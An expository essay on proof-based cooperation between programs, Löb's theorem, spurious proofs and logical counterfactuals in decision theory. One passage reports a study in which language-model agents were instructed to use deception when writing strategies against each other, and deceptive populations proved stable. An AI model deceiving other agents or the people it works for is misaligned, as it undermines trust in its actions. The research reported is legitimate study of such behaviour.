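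> If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The premise, that P is true if it is provable, is stronger than it looks. One might want to assert it of any statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture. But if Peano arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

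The proof uses a self-referring sentence S, constructed so that S is provably equivalent to □S → P. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. If S is provable, then □S → P is provable too. Since □S is also provable in that case, so is P. Therefore □S → □P.
2. By assumption □P → P, so □S → P.
3. This is equivalent to S, so S is now proved.
4. Since S has a proof, □S is provable, and step 2 then gives P.

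To apply the theorem, take two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The programs' rules give □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

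Both searches therefore succeed. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so the programs can be written in different languages and can search for proofs in theories that contradict each other. A FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent still cooperates with one that adds the opposite axiom, because both theories contain everything the argument needs.

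*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that the pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. A player who replaces one FairBot can get a payoff of at most 2, because the remaining FairBot defects against any program that defects against it.

The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. Consider a program that defects if it proves that the other will defect, and cooperates otherwise. The same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two such programs defect against each other. If two programs each match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, so the matching rule alone doesn't determine which occurs.

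### When proofs have a maximum length

Critch gives FairBot a limit of *k* characters per proof, so that its search always ends. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, two such programs defect. Löb's original theorem doesn't guarantee that a larger limit helps, because the proof it shows to exist might still be too long to find.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Suppose p(*k*) is a statement about a number *k*, and f(*k*) is a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with *k*. If a theory proves, for every *k*, that p(*k*) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then the theory proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. It follows that two bounded FairBots cooperate if their search limit is large enough.

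The proof can be much shorter than the limit because it doesn't trace the whole search. It has to refer to *k*, but Critch's proof system writes numbers in binary, so a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters takes only 333 digits to write.

The result covers more than copies of FairBot. Critch considers programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other will, using proofs up to a maximum length that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and grow fast enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specify a proof system for games of this kind and check their results with the proof assistant Lean. Some of these results are conditional on an open question about proof length.

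Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over possible opponents. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, players could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium when the distributions were more informative.

### Different functions, same move

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the other program will cooperate with it, and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. (It uses a stronger theory for the second proof, because showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.)

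The table gives each program's move against each opponent.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| CliqueBot | D | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot | C | D | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | D | C | C |

FairBot and PrudentBot make different moves against CooperateBot, so they compute different functions, but they still cooperate with each other. Since FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test, each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, as in a pair of FairBots. Coordination therefore doesn't require extensional equivalence or any of the stricter relations.

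Extensional equivalence doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot follows the same rule, so the two make the same move against every opponent. If the other player submits a program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot, FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2. JustBot also cooperates, but gets 0 because its text is different.

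Barasz and colleagues call a program *behavioural* if it treats provably equivalent opponents alike. FairBot and PrudentBot are behavioural, but CliqueBot is not. Provably equivalent programs get the same payoffs if every opponent is behavioural, but a single opponent that responds to a program's text can make their payoffs differ.

CooperateBot raises the same kind of problem as the accidental piece of paper. Its move matches the move of any program that cooperates with it, yet it doesn't respond to anything. Barasz and colleagues show that a proof-based program can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it uses only what it can prove about how each will treat it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, and so does CooperateBot, which leaves the program unable to tell them apart. PrudentBot can, because it also checks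 how its opponent treats a third program.

Barasz and colleagues argue that CooperateBot does not deserve cooperation by comparing it to a cold virus. When someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others, one could say that the virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody owes it anything in return.

### Running the other program

Proofs about a program may be impossible to find in practice, for example if the program is a large neural network. An alternative is to run the opponent and copy its move. Two programs that do only this would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved the problem in 2019 by adding a small chance, ε, of cooperating outright:

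```
def grounded_fairbot(other):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    return other(grounded_fairbot)
```

When two such programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations. The average chain contains 1/ε runs, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last run returns C and every earlier run copies it, so both programs always cooperate. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half.

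Like FairBot, this program ignores how its opponent's code is written. Different designs can also cooperate, which is the subject of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose FairBot meets Oesterheld's program. If FairBot cooperates, so does Oesterheld's program, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate. So if Oesterheld's program provably cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem its cooperation is provable. Both programs therefore cooperate, even though FairBot searches for proofs while Oesterheld's program runs simulations and uses chance.

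With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε more on average. If ε is less than one half, the expected number of simulations grows at each level and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to set how many rounds of an imagined repeated game to simulate, and it passes shortened sequences to the programs it runs, so the simulations eventually stop.

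With shared randomness, such programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinated play, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit it to. For small ε, the programs' average running time is infinite if they repeat every simulation, but if they store and reuse results, it is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

Without shared randomness, programs cannot achieve some of these outcomes. In one three-player game, everyone gets 10 if all cooperate. But a program can defect with probability ¾, using a random number that stays the same in every simulation a given player runs of it. Each of the other two players then sees it defect in every simulation or in none. Their random numbers are independent, so each has a one-in-four chance of seeing no defection, and so having no grounds to punish the program, even when it really defects. Cooper and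 colleagues calculate that this program averages more than 10 whatever punishment the others use.

### Can language models read strategies?

Until recently, programs in actual tournaments made little use of their opponents' code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 open tournament in which the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models offer another way to read an opponent's code.

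Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original code and 84.2 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name with a random string. Renaming a single variable stops CliqueBot from cooperating, but these changes lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Its predictions are still far from proof, since it was wrong about one time in seven across the two versions, and the models did worse on programs that used randomness.

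Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting per run. Before rewriting, an agent could see the opponent's previous program and the history of play. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

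The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. A judging model classed only 9.9 per cent of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one, so the agents were still responding to each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Such strategies work without reading code, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence about whether reading code helps programs cooperate.

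In a simulated evolutionary contest based on the payoffs, populations of non-deceptive agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those told only to maximise their payoff took over the population.

Glass replaces programs with short texts. One player, the dictator, sees the other player's written strategy, then either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both texts to determine what the dictator's strategy requires. Nine strategies produce 81 ordered pairings, including each strategy against itself. Glass scores the results with a logarithmic utility, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

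Mirror, which shares exactly when the other strategy would share with it, scored highest at 59.06. Always sharing scored 48.08, and always taking came last with 40.43. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings. The scores depend on which nine strategies Glass included, so the ranking may not hold for other sets of strategies.

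Mirror is a plain-language relative of FairBot, but its text doesn't determine what happens when it meets itself, because both sharing and taking fit the rule. The model shared, which Glass attributes to the model rather than to the strategy. FairBot's code does determine the outcome, because FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

### Prediction or control?

A causal decision theorist can accept all these results without accepting any new kind of control. When a player submits FairBot, the other program reads that code and responds to it. This response is an ordinary effect of submitting the code. A program equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own program.

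Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, show how far ordinary optimisation can go. Each player in their model adjusts a number θ to increase its own payoff. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own θ plus γ times the other's, so γ measures how strongly each responds to the other. Starting near the midpoint, where both cooperate half the time, selfish adjustment leads towards cooperation if γ exceeds a threshold. With *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone, the threshold is

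> (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

With Critch's payoffs, this is 0.5. Each player considers only the effects of changing its own number, including how the other player responds. Neither has to treat the other as a copy of itself.

For the same reason, Glass's result only weakly supports his claim that functional decision theory does better than causal decision theory when strategies are open. He points out that a dictator who holds all other decisions fixed always gains by taking. But a causal reasoner who chooses which text to submit, knowing that others will read it, can also see that "always take" does badly.

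The causal account has more trouble with the program's own decision. Critch notes that a program returns its move only after the events that benefit it, because the opponent has already predicted the move from the code. The move can't cause that prediction. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, a comparison Barasz and colleagues also draw. So anyone who accepts that an agent controls the contents of box B can't deny control here merely because the other program predicts and responds.

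A defender of the equivalence criterion could look for an instance of the agent inside the opponent. This works for Oesterheld's program, which runs the agent program and copies the result when it doesn't cooperate outright. That run is an instance of the agent, and the opponent's move follows from it just as the money in box B follows from the predictor's model.

It works less well for FairBot, which never runs the other program. When FairBot meets PrudentBot, its proof search succeeds and PrudentBot cooperates, so the two results correspond. But the search doesn't compute PrudentBot's function, and it would fail on a program that cooperates but can't be proved to do so in Peano arithmetic. To count the search as an instance, the defender would have to require agreement only in the case that arises, and the accidental paper also meets that requirement.

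The proof-based rule suggested for the paper does better. It counts a match only if one can prove it without finding out the output. Let A now be the statement that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and B the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. Once FairBot has passed PrudentBot's second test, A is equivalent to □B and B is equivalent to □A. A is therefore equivalent to □□A, and B to □□B. By a theorem of provability logic that Barasz and colleagues use, any two statements that satisfy the same equation of this kind are provably equivalent. So one can prove that the two programs will make the same move before working out that both cooperate. The rule still excludes CooperateBot, whose move is written directly in its code.

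However, this links the two programs' moves only when they play each other, and the programs still compute different functions. It also doesn't show that FairBot *chooses* PrudentBot's move. FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares cooperating with defecting. An agent that did compare them would need to prove what follows from each move, including the one it won't make.

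## Why can valid proofs give an agent false consequences of its options?

An agent that compares its options has to work out what follows from each, including those it then rejects. A conditional with a false premise is true whatever payoff it specifies, so a sound proof search can give the agent a false picture of an option, which may lead the agent to reject it. The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

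### How a proof can recommend the five

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, write the problem as two programs. With the variables renamed, and with *x* and *y* each standing for 0, 5 or 10, they are:

```
def universe():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5

def agent():
    search for proofs of statements of the form
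        "if agent()==5 then universe()==x, and
         if agent()==10 then universe()==y"
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

If the search goes on for long enough, the agent takes the five, although one would expect it to find the statement with *x* = 5 and *y* = 10 and take the ten. Let P be the statement "if `agent()==5` then `universe()==5`, and if `agent()==10` then `universe()==0`".

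1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach. The agent then finds a proof with *x* > *y*, so it returns 5.
2. The universe returns 5 too, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The second half begins with "if `agent()==10`", which is false, so the second half is also true.
4. So if P has such a proof, P is true.

The agent searches for proofs in a theory that can itself carry out these four steps. By the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the theory therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is then true because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, so thinking for longer won't expose a mistake.

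In the example of the accidental piece of paper, the agent mistook something else for an instance of itself. The five-and-ten problem involves a different error. Both calls to `agent()` are real instances, and if they were replaced with an open variable, the universe would pay 10 when the variable is 10 and 5 when it is 5. But this agent leaves its own code in place and works out what would follow if that code returned 10, although it returns 5. The agent doesn't test for equivalence, so even a perfect test would not prevent the error.

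Demski and Garrabrant point out that the problem is easy for an onlooker because the onlooker has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes. Making that division is most of the difficulty. Proof search had seemed attractive partly because any program provably equivalent to the agent automatically counts as a copy, so the agent needs no separate step to locate itself.

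The agent above is lopsided, since it needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. A different agent could look at short proofs first and act on the first comparison it finds. That agent takes the ten, because the true payoffs follow from the universe's code in a few lines. But if the universe does a long calculation before it pays out the ten, the natural proof has to go through that calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore that branch of the code and stays about as short as before.

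Slepnev gave another example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it 2012), posted under his LessWrong username, and credited Benja Fallenstein with noticing the general problem. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A helper program gives the agent a proof, and the agent acts on it if it is valid. The helper searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10. Nesov commented that the helper differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs. Whoever selects the proofs can therefore lead an agent that accepts every valid proof into a bad choice.

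Agents that use probabilities have a similar difficulty. To find the expected payoff of an act, such an agent needs the probability of each payoff given the act, which is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't perform the act, both numbers are zero and the result is undefined. If it is slightly uncertain, it can do the division, but the answer may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and cause many other things to go wrong. If this belief is why it always goes left, it has made the same mistake as the agent that takes the five.

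The agent could also take each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from what happens. This works in many repeated problems, but it fails when a deliberate act has different consequences from a random one. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer would reject an applicant whose policy is to steal, but might leave a rare random theft unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it or sees no point in punishing it.

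### Taking the option one has ruled out

Slepnev's original proof-seeking agent has some protection against all this, because a proof that it rejects an option would lead it to take that option. Later versions, with an oracle that answers whether a theory proves a given statement, turned this protection into an explicit rule. Its nickname is "playing chicken with the universe":

1. For each option in turn, if the theory proves that the agent doesn't take it, take it.
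2. If there is no such option, find the payoff that the theory proves for each option, and take the option with the highest.

If the theory proves only true statements, it can't prove that the agent doesn't take an option, because the first step would then make the agent take that option and the proven statement would be false. The agent therefore never acts on the first step. The theory also proves at most one payoff for each option, because two different payoffs for the same option would together imply that the agent doesn't take it. In the five-and-ten problem, the universe's code yields a proof that the ten pays 10, so there is no proof that it pays nothing, and the agent takes it. The same argument rules out a proof in Newcomb's problem that taking one box yields 42, because there is a proof that it yields 1,000,000.

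The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) announced a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal choices for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. Löb's theorem suggests why. If an agent would still reject some option after proving that it rejects it, then "if the agent provably rejects this option, it rejects it" is a theorem. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore provably rejects the option. This reasoning doesn't depend on how good the option is, so the agent would reject it even in a world where it was the best one.

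However, the rule can make it impossible to prove that two near-copies make the same choice. Suppose two prisoners both play chicken, but the first checks "cooperate" before "defect" and the second checks them in the opposite order. Neither ever acts on these checks. But if their theory were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the first prisoner would cooperate and the second would defect. The theory can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule this out or prove that the two make the same choice, even if they do. Nor can the first prisoner prove that if it cooperates, the second will too. Each program can be proved equivalent only to programs that check in a compatible order.

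A real agent has no oracle and can only search for proofs up to some length. Since it halts, tracing its program as it runs always gives a proof of what it does. The rule can only ensure that such proofs are too long for the agent to find. Suppose the agent looks for payoffs with proofs of up to *N* characters. If it finds one proof that the ten pays 10 and another that it pays nothing, it can combine them into a proof, slightly more than 2*N* characters long, that it doesn't take the ten. So the first step has to search more than twice as far as the second to rule out such a pair. Even this doesn't help if the proof of the true payoff is longer than *N* characters, because the agent then finds no proof that contradicts the false payoff.

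A weaker guarantee holds despite the time limit. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* considers theorems of the form "if the agent takes *a*, the payoff is at least *u*". If the agent acts on the theorem with the highest *u*, it makes that theorem's condition true, so it gets at least *u* if the theory is sound. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000, so the agent receives at least that much, whatever false consequences it has proved for other options. The agent can still reject an option that is better than it looks if it doesn't prove a high enough payoff for that option in time.

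### Can provability stand in for causation?

A follow-up by Slepnev, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it 2017), reduces these agents to sentences of arithmetic. An action is a sentence A, which is either true or false, and an outcome is another sentence O. With □ again meaning "provable in Peano arithmetic", A is a sentence that satisfies

> A ↔ □(A → O)

So A is true exactly when one can prove that its truth would imply the outcome. A sentence that satisfies an equation of this kind is a *modal fixed point*. O may itself refer to A, which gives these results:

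| Outcome O | What A is equivalent to | Is A true? | Is O true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | A true sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Always false | "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" | No | No |
| A | A true sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Not A | "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" | No | Yes |

A brings about the outcome unless nothing could. Slepnev calls this logical causality. With several actions and outcomes, the agent lists every provable implication from a combination of actions to a combination of outcomes and picks the actions with the best result. For example, if the desired outcome is "the first action sentence is true and the second is false", the agent makes the first true and the second false.

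The agent here has no explicit step for playing chicken, because it would act on any proof that a rejected option leads to the best outcome. Fallenstein pointed out in a comment that some false implications can remain, but only if the agent gets the best possible outcome anyway. These don't harm the agent, but they matter to someone who wants to know what the other option would have led to. *Third-person counterfactuals* describes a case in which the missing step leaves too few counterfactuals about one of two options.

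*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a closely related procedure as one of its two attempts. (A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose premise is logically impossible.) Given a description of an agent and its environment, the procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks for each action whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that outcome, and returns the first action for which it finds such a proof.

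Suppose an agent uses this procedure in a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, with possible payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting yields 3. No such proof exists because both players always make the same move. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

But the procedure fails on a much simpler agent, whose entire code is `return Low`. The options High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this agent doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it does, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it outputs Med as the agent's best option. This problem can't cause a bad choice when the procedure analyses itself. If there were a proof that it won't take some action, there would also be a proof that the action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then either take that action,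 which is a contradiction, or take another that really does lead to the best outcome. The procedure can thus make good choices itself even though it can't reliably identify the best choice for a different program.

### Does a shorter proof mark a genuine consequence?

If an option's true and false payoffs are both provable, an agent needs a criterion other than provability to tell them apart. Scott Garrabrant conjectured at a MIRI workshop that proof length might be that criterion. According to the conjecture, ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ when the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ". He offered this as a sufficient condition, not a definition, and left "genuine" and "much shorter" informal.

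The conjecture deals well with spurious proofs of the kind in the five-and-ten problem. One can prove that the ten pays 10 by reading a line of the universe's code. A spurious proof first shows that the agent doesn't take the ten, and any claim about the ten's payoff then follows in a few more steps. The denial of a false payoff follows in the same way, so the false payoff can't have a much shorter proof than its denial. When a long calculation lengthens the natural proof, the conjecture doesn't determine the payoff. A counterexample therefore needs a false consequence that is easy to prove even though it is hard or impossible to prove that the agent rejects the option.

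*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* supplies one:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if peano_arithmetic_is_consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if peano_arithmetic_proves("if A()==1 then U()==10"):
        return 1
    return 2
```

Peano arithmetic is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that it pays 0. A short version of the argument goes as follows:

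1. Suppose that A returns 1 and Peano arithmetic is consistent. Since A returns 1 only if its search succeeds, Peano arithmetic proves "if `A()==1` then `U()==10`".
2. Peano arithmetic can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves `A()==1`.
3. It therefore proves `U()==10`, and with it that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory like this that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which contradicts the supposition.

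So if A returns 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. Peano arithmetic can't prove the opposite conclusion, so under the conjecture the 0 is a genuine consequence. The agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, takes action 2 and gets 5. The conjecture still fails if the length of A's search is limited. For a limit of *n*, the length of the proof that action 1 doesn't yield 10 grows only with the logarithm of *n*, while any proof that it does must be too long for the search to find.

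The counterexample also shows where modal fixed points fail, because A is the fixed point for the outcome "`A()==1` and Peano arithmetic is consistent". Slepnev had suggested that his approach gives the right answer whenever each option provably leads to some outcome. Here action 1 provably leads to 0 and action 2 to 5, so the condition holds, but the agent still picks the worse option. Playing chicken would not have prevented the mistake either, because it ensures that an option has at most one provable payoff, and in this game the only provable payoff is wrong.

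A related game shows the cause more clearly. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless the theory proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. The theory doesn't prove this, so the agent should take action 1. Yet the modal agent takes action 2. Its theory can't rule out that the agent takes action 1, but it allows this only in the imaginary case where the theory is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent therefore evaluates action 1 by its payoff in that case, which is nothing.

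In the words of the published counterexample, the first step of the proof runs "causally backwards". The search causes the action, but the proof goes from the action to the conclusion that the search must have succeeded. When people ask what would happen if the agent returned 1, they don't mean to change what is provable as well. One participant in the discussion of the conjecture half-defended these verdicts by suggesting that the agent might consistently believe that choosing the action would make arithmetic inconsistent and so lose it the 10. The participant mostly didn't accept this defence, and it is hard to see why anyone should, because whether Peano arithmetic is consistent doesn't depend on which of two numbers a short program returns.

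*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the idea by adding the facts one wants to keep as premises. It starts from the premises that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that A returns 1. These contradict each other, so they prove both that the payoff is 10 and that it is 0. The post gives each conclusion a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the ratio of the two proof lengths. A payoff of 10 can be derived by reading the code of `U`, while deriving 0 seems to need a proof of Gödel's theorem, so 10 gets a value near 1, as intended. However, an update to the post reports a further counterexample to this version too.

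*Counterfactual Induction* builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction. To give well-defined answers about impossible worlds, it has to replace probabilities with a more general kind of valuation. But these answers can still be wrong, and the counterexamples concern whether the answers are correct.

### Cutting the link from the code to the choice

A standard way to prevent backward reasoning in a causal diagram is to cut the arrows leading into an action, set the action's value, and follow only the arrows leading out. The first of Soares and Fallenstein's two formalisations applies this method to the agent's algorithm instead of its physical act. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a single node for the algorithm has an arrow to each player's move. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent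 cooperates. The agent infers nothing about the rest of mathematics, because setting the node doesn't change anything that leads into it.

The problem is how to draw the diagram. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise its own algorithm if the other player's program were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. They also consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A search for exact copies would miss this opponent, whose move should depend on both the agent's node and a separate source of chance. They also have no general rule for how changing one algorithm's node should affect algorithms that correlate with it without referring to it.

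One could try to derive the diagram from the logic itself. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* proposes a graph with a node for every statement. A line joins two statements if a single rule of inference turns one into the other. Every rule replaces a statement with an equivalent one, so the lines have no direction. A proof of a statement is a path to it from a basic truth.

Cutting a single statement out of this graph achieves nothing, since the same proofs could run through its double negation. The proposal is therefore to cut around a set of statements chosen so that every proof of the consequence passes through at least one of them. The first step is to remove the inferences that lead to statements in the set from statements provable without it. The second is to fix each statement in the set as true or false and check which conclusions still follow.

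In the five-and-ten problem, every proof that the universe pays 5 presumably passes through some statement about what the agent returns. If we could stop proofs from deriving those statements from the agent's code, and instead fix them so that the agent returns 10, we could still prove that the universe pays 10, which is the result we want. No contradiction would arise, because the code could no longer be used to prove that the agent returns 5. But the author admits to being stuck on how to get from a single condition, such as "the agent returns 10", to the right set of statements and the right way to fix them. Choosing the set plays much the same role as finding the agent's instances, so the proposal mostly restates the difficulty.

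### What if a different choice meant different code?

All of these proposals keep the agent's code fixed and suppose that the code returns something it doesn't. Jessica Taylor, a critic of logical counterfactuals, rejects that supposition. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Since A returns X on those observations, a world in which the robot has code A and takes Y is incoherent. Taylor proposes that the robot would instead have had different code, B, and would have seen B when it looked. The code determines the whole policy, so a different policy requires different code.

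A spurious proof that code A returns 5 doesn't mislead such an agent. When the agent considers taking the ten, it supposes that its code is something other than A, so the proof doesn't apply. It can also know what A returns and still consider alternatives, and Taylor concludes that it doesn't need to play chicken.

She had previously favoured the view that there is no fact about what would have happened, only conditionals that the agent can use while it is still uncertain what it will do. Once the agent knows what it will do, every conditional about a rejected option is vacuously true. She came to think that this view makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, since the two may know different things.

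If an agent's source code depends on its policy, a different policy implies a different past. If the agent would have had code B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. One critic in the discussion argued that this could make the agent misjudge its options. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times and has learned that left pays 10. To evaluate right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be very different from the actual one, perhaps because right usually pays 100 there. The agent would then go right, expecting a payoff that isn't available in the actual world.

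Taylor replied that it is stranger still to suppose that a known optimiser, running unchanged code, picks the obviously worse option. It is easier to imagine that the agent has some other goal or isn't an optimiser. This is a fair point about coherence, but it doesn't answer the worry about bad decisions, because a coherent world can still be irrelevant to the choice. Taylor accepted that her view has much in common with evidential decision theory, and she compared the objection to a puzzle with the same structure as the gum problem. She said the theory was not yet worked out.

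If she is right, the equivalence criterion tests for the wrong relation. It holds programs fixed and picks out those that compute the same function. On Taylor's view, the agent's program varies with its choice, and what matters is which other programs would have varied with it. If an engineer loaded the same file into both prisoners, they are still linked, because a different file for one would have meant a different file for the other. But if two teams wrote equivalent programs independently, one team's code could have been different while the other's stayed the same. Contrary to the criterion's first claim, neither prisoner's choice then settles the other's, even though their programs compute the same function.

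This separates the copied card from the accidental paper, which equivalence could not do. If the agent's code had been different, the simulation would have put a different number on the card, while the paper would have read the same. But the history of the code also includes the programmers and whatever influenced them. The criterion's second claim excludes these because none of them computes the agent's function. On Taylor's view they would still vary with the choice, and an agent might pick an option because only better-funded programmers would have written code that picks it.

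## How similar must another process be before the agent's choice settles its output?

Two prisoners loaded from the same file are exact copies, but most copies differ from the original in some small way. Under the equivalence criterion, a small difference can end the agent's control entirely. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe subjunctive dependence as a link between implementations of the same mathematical function, so it excludes any process that computes a slightly different function.

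### Near-copies that fail the test

Suppose each prisoner's program is a policy. An engineer creates the second prisoner's program by copying the first's file and rewriting much of it, and introduces a bug that makes the new program choose the opposite move on observation 8191. Neither prisoner will ever receive that observation, and the programs agree on observation 1, which both will receive. But the programs compute different functions, so if both prisoners apply the criterion strictly, each treats the other's move as fixed and defects.

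The criterion would handle the bug if the second program called the first and reversed its answer on 8191. The call would be an instance of the agent, and the other prisoner's move would follow from it. If an engineer instead edited the code throughout, the second program would contain no such call.

A rare fault causes the same problem. Suppose the second prisoner has a perfect copy of the file but runs it on a worn machine that makes an error once in a thousand runs. The same input can now lead to different outputs, so the machine doesn't strictly compute any function of its input, let alone the agent's. If the error always came at the end, we could describe the machine as an instance of the agent followed by noise. But if errors can occur anywhere in the calculation, the machine may never hold the agent's exact output at any stage.

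Soares's weaker predictor, which can forecast only simple choices such as the one between the boxes, also fails the test. A model that covers only the boxes returns nothing for other observations, so it doesn't compute the agent's policy.

### MacAskill's argument from discontinuity

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates processes that model the agent from processes that merely correlate with it. He starts with predictors who don't model the agent at all. A predictor might look only at nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might instead rely on the agent's past choices, or on having painted box A in the agent's favourite colour. Each method can beat chance without using anything like the agent's program. Functional decision theory would apparently treat these predictions as mere correlations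 and recommend taking both boxes, but the intuition for taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of the theory could accept two-boxing in these cases. This seems right when the prediction is based on nationality, since an English agent who takes only box B finds it empty and would have got $1,000 by taking both. MacAskill answers that the theory then loses much of its original motivation, because it recommends one-boxing against only a small minority of possible predictors.

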